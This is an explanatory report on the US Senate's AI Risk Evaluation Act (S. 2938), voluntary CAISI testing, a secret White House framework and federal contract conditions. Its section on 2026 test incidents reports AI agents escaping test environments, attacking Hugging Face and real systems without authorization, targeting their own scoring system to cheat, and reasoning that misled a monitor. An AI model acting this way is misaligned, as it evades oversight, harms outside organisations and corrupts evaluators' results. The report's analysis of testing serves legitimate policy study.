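# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and mandatory government testing of AI models

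## The bill and the voluntary testing already in place

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) is a US Senate bill that would require government testing of the largest AI models. It would set up a testing program in the US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the national laboratories. Any developer whose model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train would have to take part. A developer that did not cooperate could not lawfully release its model and would owe a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. A developer that took part and gave DOE what it requested could release its model regardless of the test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

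Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on September 29, 2025. The Senate referred it the same day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on that committee and chairs a subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. The blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but that the AI industry's opposition might still stop it. In mid-2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter, on its page *S. 2938*, still listed the 2025 referral as the latest action and counted one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members. No vote is on record. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

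### What the tests look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a rule about them needs a specific criterion. Hawley and Blumenthal chose training compute, the total number of operations used in training, which a developer can calculate itself. The White House chose measured hacking ability, as described below.

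Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before people outside the developer can use it. Much of this testing examines how the model could help a malicious person, for example by finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing the code to exploit it, or by talking someone with modest training through the hard steps of making a chemical or biological weapon. Other tests examine what a model does without being asked. S. 2938 would have DOE collect data on loss of control, which includes a system breaking its operators' rules or subverting a shutdown mechanism, and on "scheming", which the bill defines as behavior to deceive the people who build or run the system.

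Developers frequently give government evaluators models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the version tested is often different from the one the public will get, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This is useful because safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and if it refused every request in a test, evaluators would learn about the safeguards but not about the model's underlying ability. That ability matters because users find ways around safeguards (jailbreaks), and because anyone who obtains the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can often train it to stop refusing.

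Developers already run tests of this kind, but a government has reasons to run its own. Much of what experts know about weapons is classified, so a company without cleared staff cannot easily write a realistic test of whether its model supplies information a weapon builder lacks. A company also has a financial interest in the result. And if officials learn early that a model can break into common software, they can get hospitals, banks and utilities to patch their systems before attackers have the same tool. This last concern seems to have shaped US policy the most in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the White House's testing scheme to April, when news emerged of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic.

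The bill's sponsors give another reason for the program in the statement of purposes, which is to provide Congress with empirical data on which to base later regulation. That purpose differs from deciding whether a given model is fit for release, which helps to explain why the bill attaches no consequence to a bad result.

### The CAISI agreements

So far the US government has tested American companies' frontier models mainly by agreement with them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, does the testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later remade and renamed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI is now officially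 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The office announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

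The office's mandate is narrower than the one S. 2938 would give DOE. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not mention loss of control or scheming. The May announcement does not mention any duty to submit a particular model or any penalty for withholding one.

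CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model when the developer controls access to it. It does not need one for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, CAISI could assess it without asking. But the model was by then available to everyone else too, so this kind of testing can inform the public only after release.

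Voluntary testing rests on agreements between companies and officials, so it can also change when the officials do. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They were to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A month later an Associated Press story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISI officials as informally reporting to a White House office and raised the question of the center's independence. Neither report shows that anyone altered a test result, but they do show how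 easily an administration can rearrange an office whose testing work Congress has not written into law.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump created a second voluntary scheme, in addition to the CAISI agreements, on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns the cyber defense of government systems and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to build two things.

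One was a classified set of benchmarks for the hacking ability of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework, outlined in the order. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to give them an early start on securing critical infrastructure.

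The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no length for the stage between that release and the public one. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release, which is not quite accurate. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, which welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

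Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A president needs a legal basis to forbid a company to publish its product, and a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order, which cites no statute for that purpose. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under the order alone if the government took longer than 30 days.

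The White House declared the framework finished by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The text is still secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and sued on September 1. The nonprofit argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and that the public knows neither the criteria nor the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government first responded with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus published samples in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), but could learn little from the pages beyond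 the names of two officials involved.

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce the main documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The letter came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which the small blog Bot Mutiny went through in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they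 had settled the rules for doing so. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal, and no release of the framework's text has come to light since.

Critics dispute how voluntary the scheme is in practice. In June the administration forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access by applying export controls to them, and the Center for American Progress concluded that the framework had become de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published later that month by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, made the same charge. It also cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had apparently gone only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request. Conner (2026) gives the same description of the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the law and security site Lawfare.

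The export controls are the strongest part of this evidence, but they rest on a separate body of law and predate the framework. They show that the government had another way to keep a model from the public. They don't show whether it would treat a developer that declined to join the framework the same way, and the White House is withholding the one document that might settle this. The restriction on Anthropic did not last, and a later version of Fable is on the open market.

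### Agreement, contract condition or mandate

Testing before release can have three legal bases: a voluntary agreement, a contract condition, or a statutory mandate. No law requires a company to accept a voluntary agreement, and the CAISI agreements and the June framework are both voluntary on paper. A company must meet a contract condition to win or keep federal contracts, but can avoid it by not selling to the government. S. 2938 would create a statutory mandate, which is a duty that an act of Congress places on every developer it covers, whether or not the developer sells to the government.

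They differ most in what happens to a company that refuses:

- Under a voluntary agreement, the company breaks no rule and can release its model when it likes, though it may lose official goodwill.
- Under a contract condition, it loses its federal business and can go on selling to everyone else.
- Under a statutory mandate, it breaks the law, and under S. 2938 it could not release the model at all without a fine that grows by the day.

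In practice, a voluntary agreement can come to work like a condition for government contracts. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that the order contains no penalty for staying out of the framework. But they warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in securing government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming a trusted partner. This is the lawyers' forecast, and no published rule ties contracts to the framework, but a developer with large federal customers would still have reason to take the warning seriously.

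S. 2938 would not end the voluntary testing. Its text mentions neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it eight months before the June order. If Congress passed it unchanged, the law would require a developer above the compute threshold to cooperate with DOE, but the developer could also keep its agreement with CAISI, so two federal offices could test the same model.

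## What the bill requires before release, and what the program does

Section 4 of S. 2938 places two duties on a developer whose model passes the compute threshold. The developer must "participate in the program" that section 5 sets up inside DOE, and it must give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials and information that DOE needs to run the program. The developer may not release the model unless it meets both duties. The bill does not define "participate".

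The text lists five kinds of material that DOE may request:

- the model's code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- its "interface engine or other implementation", a phrase with no settled technical meaning that probably refers to the software through which people use the model;
- detailed information about its training, its architecture or "other aspects".

A request "may include" the items on this list, but DOE can ask for any material it needs for the program. In a supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, says developers would have to disclose essentially everything about a system and how they made it.

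Most of this would be useful in testing. With the weights, DOE could run the model on its own classified computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Evaluators who can reach a model only through the developer's servers often cannot do this. DOE's evaluators could also use the training data to check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

A developer has to give DOE these materials only if DOE asks for them. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* both describe a duty to submit product information before deployment. But the bill's text doesn't require developers to submit anything unprompted, or to tell DOE that a new model exists. DOE could perhaps work around this by sending every large developer a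 standing request for news of its training runs. A developer might object that such a request was not "necessary to carry out the program", and a court would then have to decide.

MIRI regrets that the bill does not require disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses it internally. However, the duty to answer DOE's requests is not limited to the period before release, and the definition of a developer includes a company that has taken steps to start a training run. DOE could therefore ask about a finished model that the company uses only in-house. Its power over a half-trained model is less certain, because the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of compute. In either case, DOE would need to know what to ask about.

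Section 4(b) bars any person from deploying a covered model "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access. Because the condition applies to the company, a literal reading would prevent a company that owed DOE documents about one model from lawfully releasing a different one. The bill also penalizes a breach of section 4(a) by itself, so a developer that refused a request would break the law even if it released nothing.

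### The program's eight activities

Section 5(b) gives the program eight tasks, and the first three concern testing. DOE must offer "standardized and classified testing" to collect data on how likely a given model is to cause an adverse AI incident, a term the bill defines at length. Its methods must be at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expects in the real world, and must include attacks by red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. It must also arrange independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible". The bill does not specify who would be blind to what. The stated aim of these assessments is "transparency and reliability", but they would be classified, so any transparency would be limited to people with clearances.

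The fourth task is a formal report to the developer that identifies the risks and safety measures DOE evaluated. No clause requires DOE to publish the report, although Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Congress would get regular analysis from the program, but the public would see only what DOE or Congress chose to release.

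In the other four tasks, DOE would use test data to give advice. It would develop recommended protocols for containing dangerous models and responding when something goes wrong, supply evidence for future standards and regulation, help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human control, and draw up options for government oversight of superintelligence.

### Participation or approval

The bill creates a participation gate, which lets developers release a model once they have cooperated with testing, whatever the results. Some later bills would instead create an approval gate, which requires a reviewer to judge the results acceptable before release.

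The bill's text supports this reading. The ban on deployment depends only on the two duties in section 4(a), and both concern what the developer does, not how its model performs. Section 5 sets no passing score and gives the Secretary no power to reject a model, attach conditions to its release or recall it. The containment and mitigation measures that result from testing are recommendations. The bill also requires the Secretary to recommend "licensing requirements" to Congress within a year, which would be odd if the bill already created a license.

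Several press accounts nonetheless described the bill as requiring government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that a developer would pay a fine for operating without "government clearance". The bill contains no such criteria. The article seems to have mistaken the list of materials that DOE may request for a list of standards, since it gives training data and model weights as examples of what the criteria would examine. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of submission for "testing and approval". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the clauses accurately but called the result "pre-market approvals". None of the three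 cites a clause that would let DOE refuse a model. The sponsors' memo, as Axios reported it, was closer to the text in saying that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

A better argument for the approval reading is that DOE could use its powers to hold up a release. Reason quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives DOE no legal veto, but it doesn't cap the number of requests DOE may make or require anyone to certify that a developer has answered them all. A developer with an outstanding request is arguably out of compliance, and a developer that is out of compliance cannot release its model. An official who disliked a test result or the company could therefore delay the release by making more requests.

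Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical facility security, made a related objection. Coyle accepted that the bill does not allow DOE to regulate developers, but argued that a duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, is "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. Coyle also noted that nothing in the bill prohibits DOE from regulating. That last point is weak because a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so DOE could not derive a licensing power from the bill's silence. The objection about information is stronger, since DOE could delay a release by requesting more information, without any further authority. How long it could do so would depend on how strictly courts read the word "necessary", and on whether they considered a developer compliant if it had answered all earlier requests but a new one was pending.

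### From enactment to sunset

All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The table uses December 15, 2026 as an example, which is unlikely but falls within the current Congress.

| Time after enactment | What happens | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The duties and the ban on noncompliant release take effect | December 15, 2026 |
| Day 90 | Deadline for DOE to establish the program | March 15, 2027 |
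| Day 360 | Deadline for DOE's first plan for permanent oversight | December 10, 2027 |
| Every year after that | DOE updates the plan and sends it to Congress | By December 10, from 2028 |
| 7 years | The program ends unless Congress renews it | December 15, 2033 |

The first row is an inference. S. 2938 sets no effective date for the developers' duties, and a federal law without one normally takes effect when the president signs it. Developers would therefore have to join a program that DOE might not create for another 90 days. On the harshest reading, nobody could comply during that time, so nobody could release a covered model. A court would more likely find that a company cannot breach a duty to join a program that does not exist. But because fines would accrue for each day of a violation, companies would want Congress to settle the matter in the text.

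The bill leaves a similar gap when the program ends, because the sunset clause ends only "the program" and no clause ends the duties in section 4. Those duties would presumably have no effect, because there would be no program to join and none for which DOE could need materials.

The interval between the second and third rows is short. If DOE used all 90 days to establish the program, it would have 270 days to test models, analyze the results and write a recommendation for regulating the whole industry. As Coyle pointed out, the bill provides no new funding, so DOE could move staff and computers from other work or wait for an appropriation. The bill asks DOE to suggest additional funding for a permanent framework in its plan, but DOE would have run the first tests without that money.

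### One model from request to release

Suppose a company finishes training a covered model in the summer of 2028. DOE learns of it, perhaps from the company's announcement, and requests the weights, the code and a description of the training. The company sends them. DOE runs its standardized tests, a red team tries to defeat the safeguards, and an outside assessor with security clearances repeats part of the work. DOE then reports to the company that the model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and recommends that the company restrict access to the model.

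Under S. 2938, the company can release the model anyway. It does not have to adopt the recommendation, answer the report or tell its customers about it. It might well withhold the model, since releasing a product after an official warning could hurt it in a later lawsuit or with its government customers.

The text is less clear about when the company may release the model. If the company has "participated" once it hands over the model and answers DOE's questions, it can release while the tests are still running, and the testing may not be pre-deployment testing at all. If participation lasts until DOE finishes, the company has to wait. S. 2938 sets no deadline for DOE and no minimum testing time, whereas the White House's voluntary framework limits the government's early access to 30 days. The sponsors plainly want testing to come first, which supports the second reading, but the ban refers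 to compliance, not to the completion of a test.

The bill also has no rules for protecting what developers hand over. Every additional place that stores a model's weights is another target for thieves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes precautions the company has taken, including cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. S. 2938 would not require DOE to match these precautions. Government rules on classified information would protect the classified part of the testing, but weights that arrive as a company's commercial property are not automatically classified.

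Coyle also worries that nothing in the bill limits DOE's sharing of the information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of disclosure under that law looks modest, because it has exemptions for trade secrets and classified records, and officials have used exemptions freely to withhold the White House framework. Sharing within the government is the more realistic worry, because the bill does not specify which other agencies may see a developer's code and weights or what they may use them for.

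### What counts as an adverse AI incident

DOE's main task in testing is to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". In the U.S. Senate text, an incident qualifies if it involves any of these:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organization or other adversary will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
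- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming behavior;
- an attempt at any of the above.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as any of seven behaviors. The system may act against its instructions or programming, deviate from its operators' rules, or change its operating rules or safety constraints without permission. It may also operate beyond its intended scope, pursue goals its operators did not intend, or subvert oversight or shutdown. The seventh category covers other unpredictable behavior "harmful to humanity", and it is the only one that mentions harm. Read literally, the definition includes a chatbot that answers in English after its user asked for French, because it acted against its instructions. Almost every model would therefore show "loss of control" in testing, and DOE would have to create a severity scale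 to make its figures useful.

Scheming behavior is narrower because it requires deception. It includes hiding true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. It overlaps with loss of control, so one act could count as both.

Some parts of these definitions are much easier to test than others:

| Part of the definition | What a test could measure | What it would leave uncertain |
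|---|---|---|
| Breaking instructions or rules, exceeding the intended scope | How often the model breaks clear rules in set tasks | The rate in ordinary use |
| Changing safety constraints, subverting oversight or shutdown | What the model does in a simulation when an operator restricts it or switches it off | Whether it would act the same way outside a simulation |
| Unintended goals, hidden capabilities | Whether its behavior changes when it has a reason to underperform or to expect no observer | Its goals, which evaluators have to infer |
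| Weaponization, threats to infrastructure | How much help it gives with a weapon, or how well it attacks a replica of a real network | Whether an adversary would obtain it and succeed |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets | Very little before release | Nearly everything, since the effect depends on how people use many systems over years |

The statutory word "likelihood" makes this harder. Evaluators can count how often something happens in their own tests, but DOE would need to know how often it will happen after release, with different users, tools and safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reported that AISI had disabled safeguards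 and allowed unrestricted internet access, so the 8% rate is not a reliable forecast for the public versions.

### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, developers or evaluators disclosed several cases, including the UK one, in which models under test had acted against real outside organizations. These cases are the best recent evidence of what a program like DOE's could learn and what it could get wrong.

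OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, saying that its models had left an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Early accounts mentioned one or two agents, but an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

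The agents were trying to do well on a safety test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, said they kept coordinating after they had the answers and turned to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), which reported Cotra's account, also says that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. This is a serious problem for any evaluator, because a model that can tamper with its own score can make a test falsely reassuring.

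After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. It reported three cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth, dating from January, in September. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, and the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The models then gained unauthorized access to real systems. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

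In the UK case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI thought the incident might also have happened partly because evaluators had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Of the 19 unauthorized actions, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real-world harm. AISI ended the tests when it found out and asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported.

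Anthropic's pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and set a task with no legitimate solution. It then built such a test, a simulated replication in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the result does not show what they would do on a real network. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use.

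Evaluators cannot simply rely on a model's written reasoning to fill that gap. Anthropic first concluded from the models' reasoning that they had believed they were in a simulation. It later weakened that claim after experiments in which clearer signs that the situation was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until the evidence became unambiguous. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. The investigators at OpenAI had a similar difficulty because they had only six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think this agent had deceived them but could not confirm this.

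These problems affect tests of behavior more than tests of ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended system in a test, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. Failing to break in is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since better tools or a more patient user might have gotten more out of it. DOE could report a dangerous ability with some confidence, but it would have much weaker grounds for reporting that a model does not scheme. A participation gate at least avoids treating a clean result as proof of safety. Supporters of stricter rules could reply that poor tests are a reason to delay release until better ones exist.

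The incidents also matter for DOE because Section 5 would require it to attack models with expert red teams and strong jailbreaks, the sort of work in which these accidents happened, but the bill sets no safety rules for the tests. Since August, Anthropic has asked every outside organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, they should isolate the test from the internet and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, instruct the model on what it may and may not do, and monitor each run so that someone can stop it. A developer can set such terms now because testing is voluntary. Under S. 2938, a developer that withheld its weights because it thought DOE's test environment was unsafe would risk breaking the law.

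Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says that pre-deployment testing matters but "is not enough", and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong after release. Biometric Update, which quoted Ho, noted that the bill only partly covers this through yearly updates to Congress and creates no standing system for reporting incidents. The duty to answer DOE's requests continues after release, so DOE could request information about a released model at any time, but it would have to hear about an incident before it could ask about it.

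### The plan for a permanent framework

The program's most consequential product would probably be the plan due on day 360, in which the Secretary must summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. The plan must also outline automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. This monitoring could let the government detect a large training run even if the developer hadn't reported it, which would fill one of the gaps in section 4. The Secretary must also use the plan to propose ways to keep the rules current as algorithms become more efficient, consider whether Congress should create a new office or agency, and assess whether the tested systems could exceed human oversight or pose existential risks.

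A separate clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to have all three traits also counts. This is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, because a system that only equals people in most domains can qualify.

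AI systems can already partly meet the condition about working autonomously. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, though on one narrow task rather than broad objectives. DOE might therefore have to start work on the nationalization options well before anyone agreed that superintelligence was near.

Reason called the nationalization clause ominous, while MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. The clause's legal effect would be modest, since DOE would have to write down options but could not take over a company unless Congress passed another law. A future Congress or president could still take up DOE's work on what nationalizing an AI developer might involve.

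The case for gathering data first is that Congress does not yet know enough to regulate well. It can compel disclosure now, find out which risks are real and how to measure them, and write permanent rules later. Chris MacKenzie made this argument for the bill in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports it. MIRI adds that the program would give DOE the technical capacity to judge AI risks and would show that mandatory evaluation can work. Hawley made a more modest case in September 2026. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

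Opponents think the data would serve mainly to prepare a licensing regime, and the bill's wording gives them some support. It says the plan "shall" recommend licensing requirements, along with standards and certification, which is stronger than MIRI's description of a plan that "can include" licensing. If a year of testing found little danger, the Secretary would still have to recommend some form of license, or else interpret the instruction loosely enough to recommend none. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated purpose of basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing. A neutral version would ask the Secretary to recommend whether to require licenses at all.

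Supporters and critics largely agree that the bill would prepare the way for more government oversight, but disagree about whether that is desirable. MIRI counts a precedent for imposing costs on AI development among the bill's benefits and hopes that the plan will begin a longer process of oversight. Critics tend to leave out that each further step would need a new act of Congress. Even if DOE recommended licensing every year until the program ended, it would not gain the power to issue or refuse a license.

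The events of 2026 have also made data gathering seem slow to some of the bill's natural allies. In a September letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The inadequacy of industry evaluations is a good argument for government testing. But if the doubts are gone, it is less obvious why Congress should wait a year for a recommendation, which is awkward for a bill that mainly collects evidence.

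Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for considerably more the day after Solender's article appeared. Their letter called for binding, government-set safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation before a company deploys a model publicly or internally. S. 2938 would require evaluation, with independent assessors where feasible, but it contains no binding safety standards and does not require evaluation before internal use.

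## How a federal contract condition would work

Four months before that letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a way to compel testing without waiting for Congress. The group wrote to President Trump on May 11, 2026, amid reports that the White House intended to screen frontier models before release. It suggested that the government stop buying from large developers whose models had not passed a test.

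NIST and CAISI would first write the evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats. A developer could then hold federal contracts only after completing a pre-deployment evaluation based on these and "receiving a greenlight for release". The group also wanted AI laboratories to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. It endorsed the White House's focus on hacking ability and also asked for tests covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It listed other areas to consider, including deceptive models and models that copy themselves.

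Companies would have to pass the review to be eligible for federal contracts, Reuters reported in Godoy's article *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The group was asking for more than S. 2938 does, because the results would determine eligibility. But the sanction would be weaker, since a company that failed would lose only its federal customers.

The group's letter does not specify who would grant the greenlight, what result it would require, how long a developer might wait, or whether a developer could appeal a refusal. CAISI would have "at a minimum" an advisory role, so another office might make the decision.

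The group did foresee one kind of abuse, and asked that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already begun such a dispute early in 2026, over limits on military use of the company's models, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. An agency angry with a supplier could punish it by withholding a greenlight, and a vague standard would make this hard for the supplier to prove.

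The administration did not take up the idea in the executive order that followed three weeks later.

### From a policy to a signed contract

A contracting officer can hold a company only to the terms in its contract, so a president's policy has to become a contract clause. Usually, the president issues an order, and the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most agency purchases, drafts the clause and takes public comment. A quicker route is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its standard rules for a whole category of contracts.

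The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts that other agencies buy through, used the quicker route for its own AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It published a first draft on March 6, 2026 and a revised one on June 17, then issued the clause as a class deviation at the end of September, effective October 19. The clause will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A testing clause could take the same path, and seven or eight months from first draft to taking effect is fast for federal procurement. But a GSA deviation governs only contracts under GSA's own rules, so the Pentagon and other agencies would need their own clauses.

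Companies would first see the condition in a solicitation, the document in which an agency invites offers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. A testing clause would presumably go further and require each bidder to name the model it is offering and certify that the model has its greenlight, with liability for fraud if the certificate is false. The contracting officer would check the certificate rather than the model, which is sensible because few contracting officers could judge a test of virology knowledge. But the certificate would have to identify exactly which version CAISI tested, since that version may have fewer safeguards than the one an agency buys.

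### Other companies' models and existing contracts

Many agencies get a model through a reseller, a cloud platform, or another company's software rather than directly from its developer. The company that signs the contract may then have no say over when the developer releases a model, and no access to the test results. The government could publish a list of cleared models, so that a reseller would only have to check the list. Or it could require the seller to pass the duty down to its suppliers, which procurement lawyers call a flowdown.

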